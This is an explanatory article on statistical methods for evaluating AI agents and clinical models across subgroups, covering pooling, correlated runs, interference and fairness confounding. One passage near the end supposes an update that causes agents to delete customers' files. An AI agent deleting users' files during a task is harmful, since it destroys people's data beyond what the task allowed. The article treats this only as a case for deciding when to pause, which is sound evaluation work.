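The worst subgroup found in a search usually looks worse than it is. Suppose 20 subgroups each have 50 tasks and a true failure rate of 10%. The worst of them will typically show a failure rate of about 18% by chance alone, but its expected rate on 50 new tasks is still 10%. Even when a subgroup really is weak, selecting it for its high failure rate tends to inflate the gap, so the evaluator should estimate the gap from the new tasks alone.

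Setting aside part of the original data for this check takes less work, but Collins and colleagues generally advise against splitting a dataset at random when developing a clinical model. Splitting leaves too little data for either developing or testing the model, and it tempts researchers to keep splitting until they like the result. Both halves also come from the same source, so a fault in how the hospital recorded its patients would affect both. An evaluator who can run agents on new tasks avoids these problems, but needs enough of them. A sample of 40 new tasks would usually fail to confirm a real drop from 95% to 85%.

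### Pooling small subgroups

Some subgroups will never have enough data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reports a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Evaluators often drop such small subgroups or merge them into an "other" category, which can hide any failure in them.

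Partial pooling keeps the subgroup but combines its result with everyone else's:

pooled estimate = *w* × subgroup's rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate

The weight *w* is *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²), where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates across subgroups and *s* is the standard error of this subgroup's rate. A subgroup with few tasks has a large *s*, so its estimate moves most of the way to the overall rate. This makes each estimate somewhat biased but much less noisy, and usually closer to the true rate on average.

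Pooling can also hide a failing subgroup. Suppose the overall success rate is 95%, *τ* is five percentage points, and the agents succeed on 14 of 20 tasks in one subgroup. The subgroup's raw success rate is 70%, but its pooled estimate is 90%. With the same raw rate over 500 tasks, the pooled estimate would be 74%. Yet even the 20 tasks are strong evidence of a problem, because a subgroup with a true success rate of 95% would fail six or more of 20 tasks only about once in 3,000 times. Pooling discounts this evidence because it assumes that true rates far from the average are rare. Reporting the raw count of 14 out of 20 beside the pooled estimate would let readers see the possible problem.

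Herlihy and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling data across related subgroups. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80, but it can still differ from the estimates for all of those groups if the data are strong enough. Their method was considerably more accurate than estimating each subgroup separately, especially for small subgroups. It helps least when a failure affects only one rare combination of traits, because the related subgroups then show no problem.

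### Two hundred records from twenty runs

All these calculations assume independent results, which agents in the same run rarely produce. If each run has *m* agents and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Twenty runs with ten agents each produce 200 records. If *ρ*, the correlation between outcomes in the same run, is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the records provide as much information as about 36 independent ones. For a success rate of 95%, the textbook margin of error grows from three percentage points to seven. Adding runs helps reduce it, but adding agents to each run hardly does, because the effective number of records per run can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is two here.

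The correlation depends on what the records share. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 between repeated attempts at the same question. They calculate that spreading 400 attempts evenly over 100 questions can give a standard error 68% lower than spreading them evenly over ten. Even a small correlation can increase the number of runs needed. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), where 360 runs used only 36 facts, a correlation of 0.077 raised that number from 97 to 164 per group.

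Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, measured the correlation between agents that had talked to one another. Eight copies of one model, each with a different private brief, spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget and then answered a short personality questionnaire. The correlation between copies in the same run ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, which gives a design effect of up to 1.9. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be too high for that experiment and too low for DPBench's deadlocks, where the correlation is perfect.

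The safest approach is to reduce each run to one number, such as its success rate, and compare the runs. Zheng and colleagues did this for changes in the questionnaire answers. In one of their two budget scenarios, all eight runs with conversation showed larger changes than any of the five without it. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, so this result would have a probability of 0.0008 if conversation made no difference. Part of the change may have come from the copies writing more text, since copies that wrote at length on their own also changed.

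With three runs per version, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs between the two versions, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 0.10. An evaluator using this test therefore needs at least four runs of each version to reach the 5% level, no matter how many agents each run contains.

### Comparing agents that affect one another

The design effect corrects the margin of error around an average, but it can't correct a comparison that interference has distorted. Suppose ten agents share a queue of 100 tasks. The five with a new model complete 12 each and the five with the old model complete eight each, so the new model looks 50% better. The agents with the new model completed more only because they reached the tasks first. If all ten used the new model, they would still share 100 tasks and complete ten each. Assigning models to agents at random doesn't prevent this, as Project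 Deal showed.

Randomising whole runs avoids this. The evaluator tosses a coin before each run to decide whether all its agents get the old or the new model, then compares the runs' totals. In the queue example, both kinds of run would complete 100 tasks. For live systems, *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes giving isolated pools of workers one configuration for a fixed period, then switching them in a random order. All the requests in a period count as repeated observations of one unit, because they share queues and schedulers. The evaluator also has to check whether effects such as a backlog carry over from one period to the next.

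Randomly assigning models to DPBench's seats in each run, like swapping two agents, helps to distinguish a weak model from a bad seat. The agents still affect one another, so the result applies only to that mixture of models. An operator who plans to replace every agent at once would learn more from randomising whole runs, while one who expects old and new agents to work together for months would also need the mixed runs.

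### When the cases differ

A gap between subgroups can be real and still be weak evidence of how the system treats similar cases. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which patients will keep using opioids after surgery. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. This surprised the researchers, because fewer than 5% of the patients were Black and models usually do worse for small groups.

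The researchers matched each Black patient with one or two White patients who were similar in characteristics such as age, pain and other illnesses. The AUC for the matched White patients was 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the number of matches, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. The likely reason is that the Black patients' risks varied more. A model can easily rank a patient at very high risk above one at very low risk, so a varied group produces a higher AUC even if the model is no better at judging any individual. The high AUC also didn't show that Black patients were doing well, since 26% of them kept using opioids, compared with 20% of White patients.

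Matching only reduced the difference in AUC from about 0.07 to about 0.04 or 0.05. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, partly because matching discarded most of the White patients, which made the interval for the rest much wider. Ladhania and colleagues acknowledge that matching can't rule out other causes, such as unequal access to care or errors in the records.

The following invented figures show the same kind of problem for support agents.

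| | English requests solved | Turkish requests solved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 882 of 900 (98%) | 392 of 400 (98%) |
| Difficult | 68 of 100 (68%) | 408 of 600 (68%) |
| All | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

If Turkish customers happen to own a product that is harder to repair, the difficulty of their requests explains the 15-point gap. But suppose a request counts as difficult when it takes more than ten messages, and Turkish requests take longer because the agents misunderstand Turkish. Adjusting for difficulty would then hide the harm, since the extra messages are part of it. A feature is usually safe to adjust for if the system could not have influenced it and it doesn't reflect the unfairness under study. Past medical costs don't meet the second condition, as Obermeyer and colleagues showed in their study of a care programme.

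Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the most accurate possible model usually scores differently for subgroups whose cases differ, and that equal scores don't prove a model is fair. If the same features lead to the same outcomes in every subgroup, a model that uses only those features should do equally well on similar cases. A gap that remains after matching similar cases suggests that the features mean different things in different subgroups or that something important is missing. Neither raw nor matched comparisons are reliable if the records leave people out because of their outcomes, as when customers who give up never appear in the log. Evaluators therefore need to state how they think the data arose before they interpret a gap between matched cases.

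Even if the adjustment is sound, one in five Turkish requests still goes unsolved, so the company may want to improve its handling of the difficult product. Reporting both the raw and the adjusted gap shows who gets worse service and whether the agents treat similar requests alike.

### How much proof to ask for

The right standard of proof depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that, in one subgroup, an update may be causing agents to delete customers' files. Pausing the update for a week costs $2,000, and leaving it running costs $50,000 if the problem is real. Pausing is cheaper on average if the chance that the problem is real exceeds 2,000/50,000, or 4%. Two deletions in 15 runs could justify a pause, even though the evidence would be far too weak for a published claim about the subgroup.

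A claim that the new version is better for some subgroup needs stronger evidence, such as a prediction made in advance and confirmed on a fresh sample. If the claim is wrong, the operator may move every customer in that subgroup to a worse system and stop looking for problems. Waiting another week for confirmation usually does little harm.

Stopping something can look cautious and still do harm, though. The FDA left women out of its approval of aspirin until 1998, which may have kept some women from getting a useful treatment. A pause based on weak evidence should come with a date for a larger test and a commitment to restart the update if that test finds no problem.
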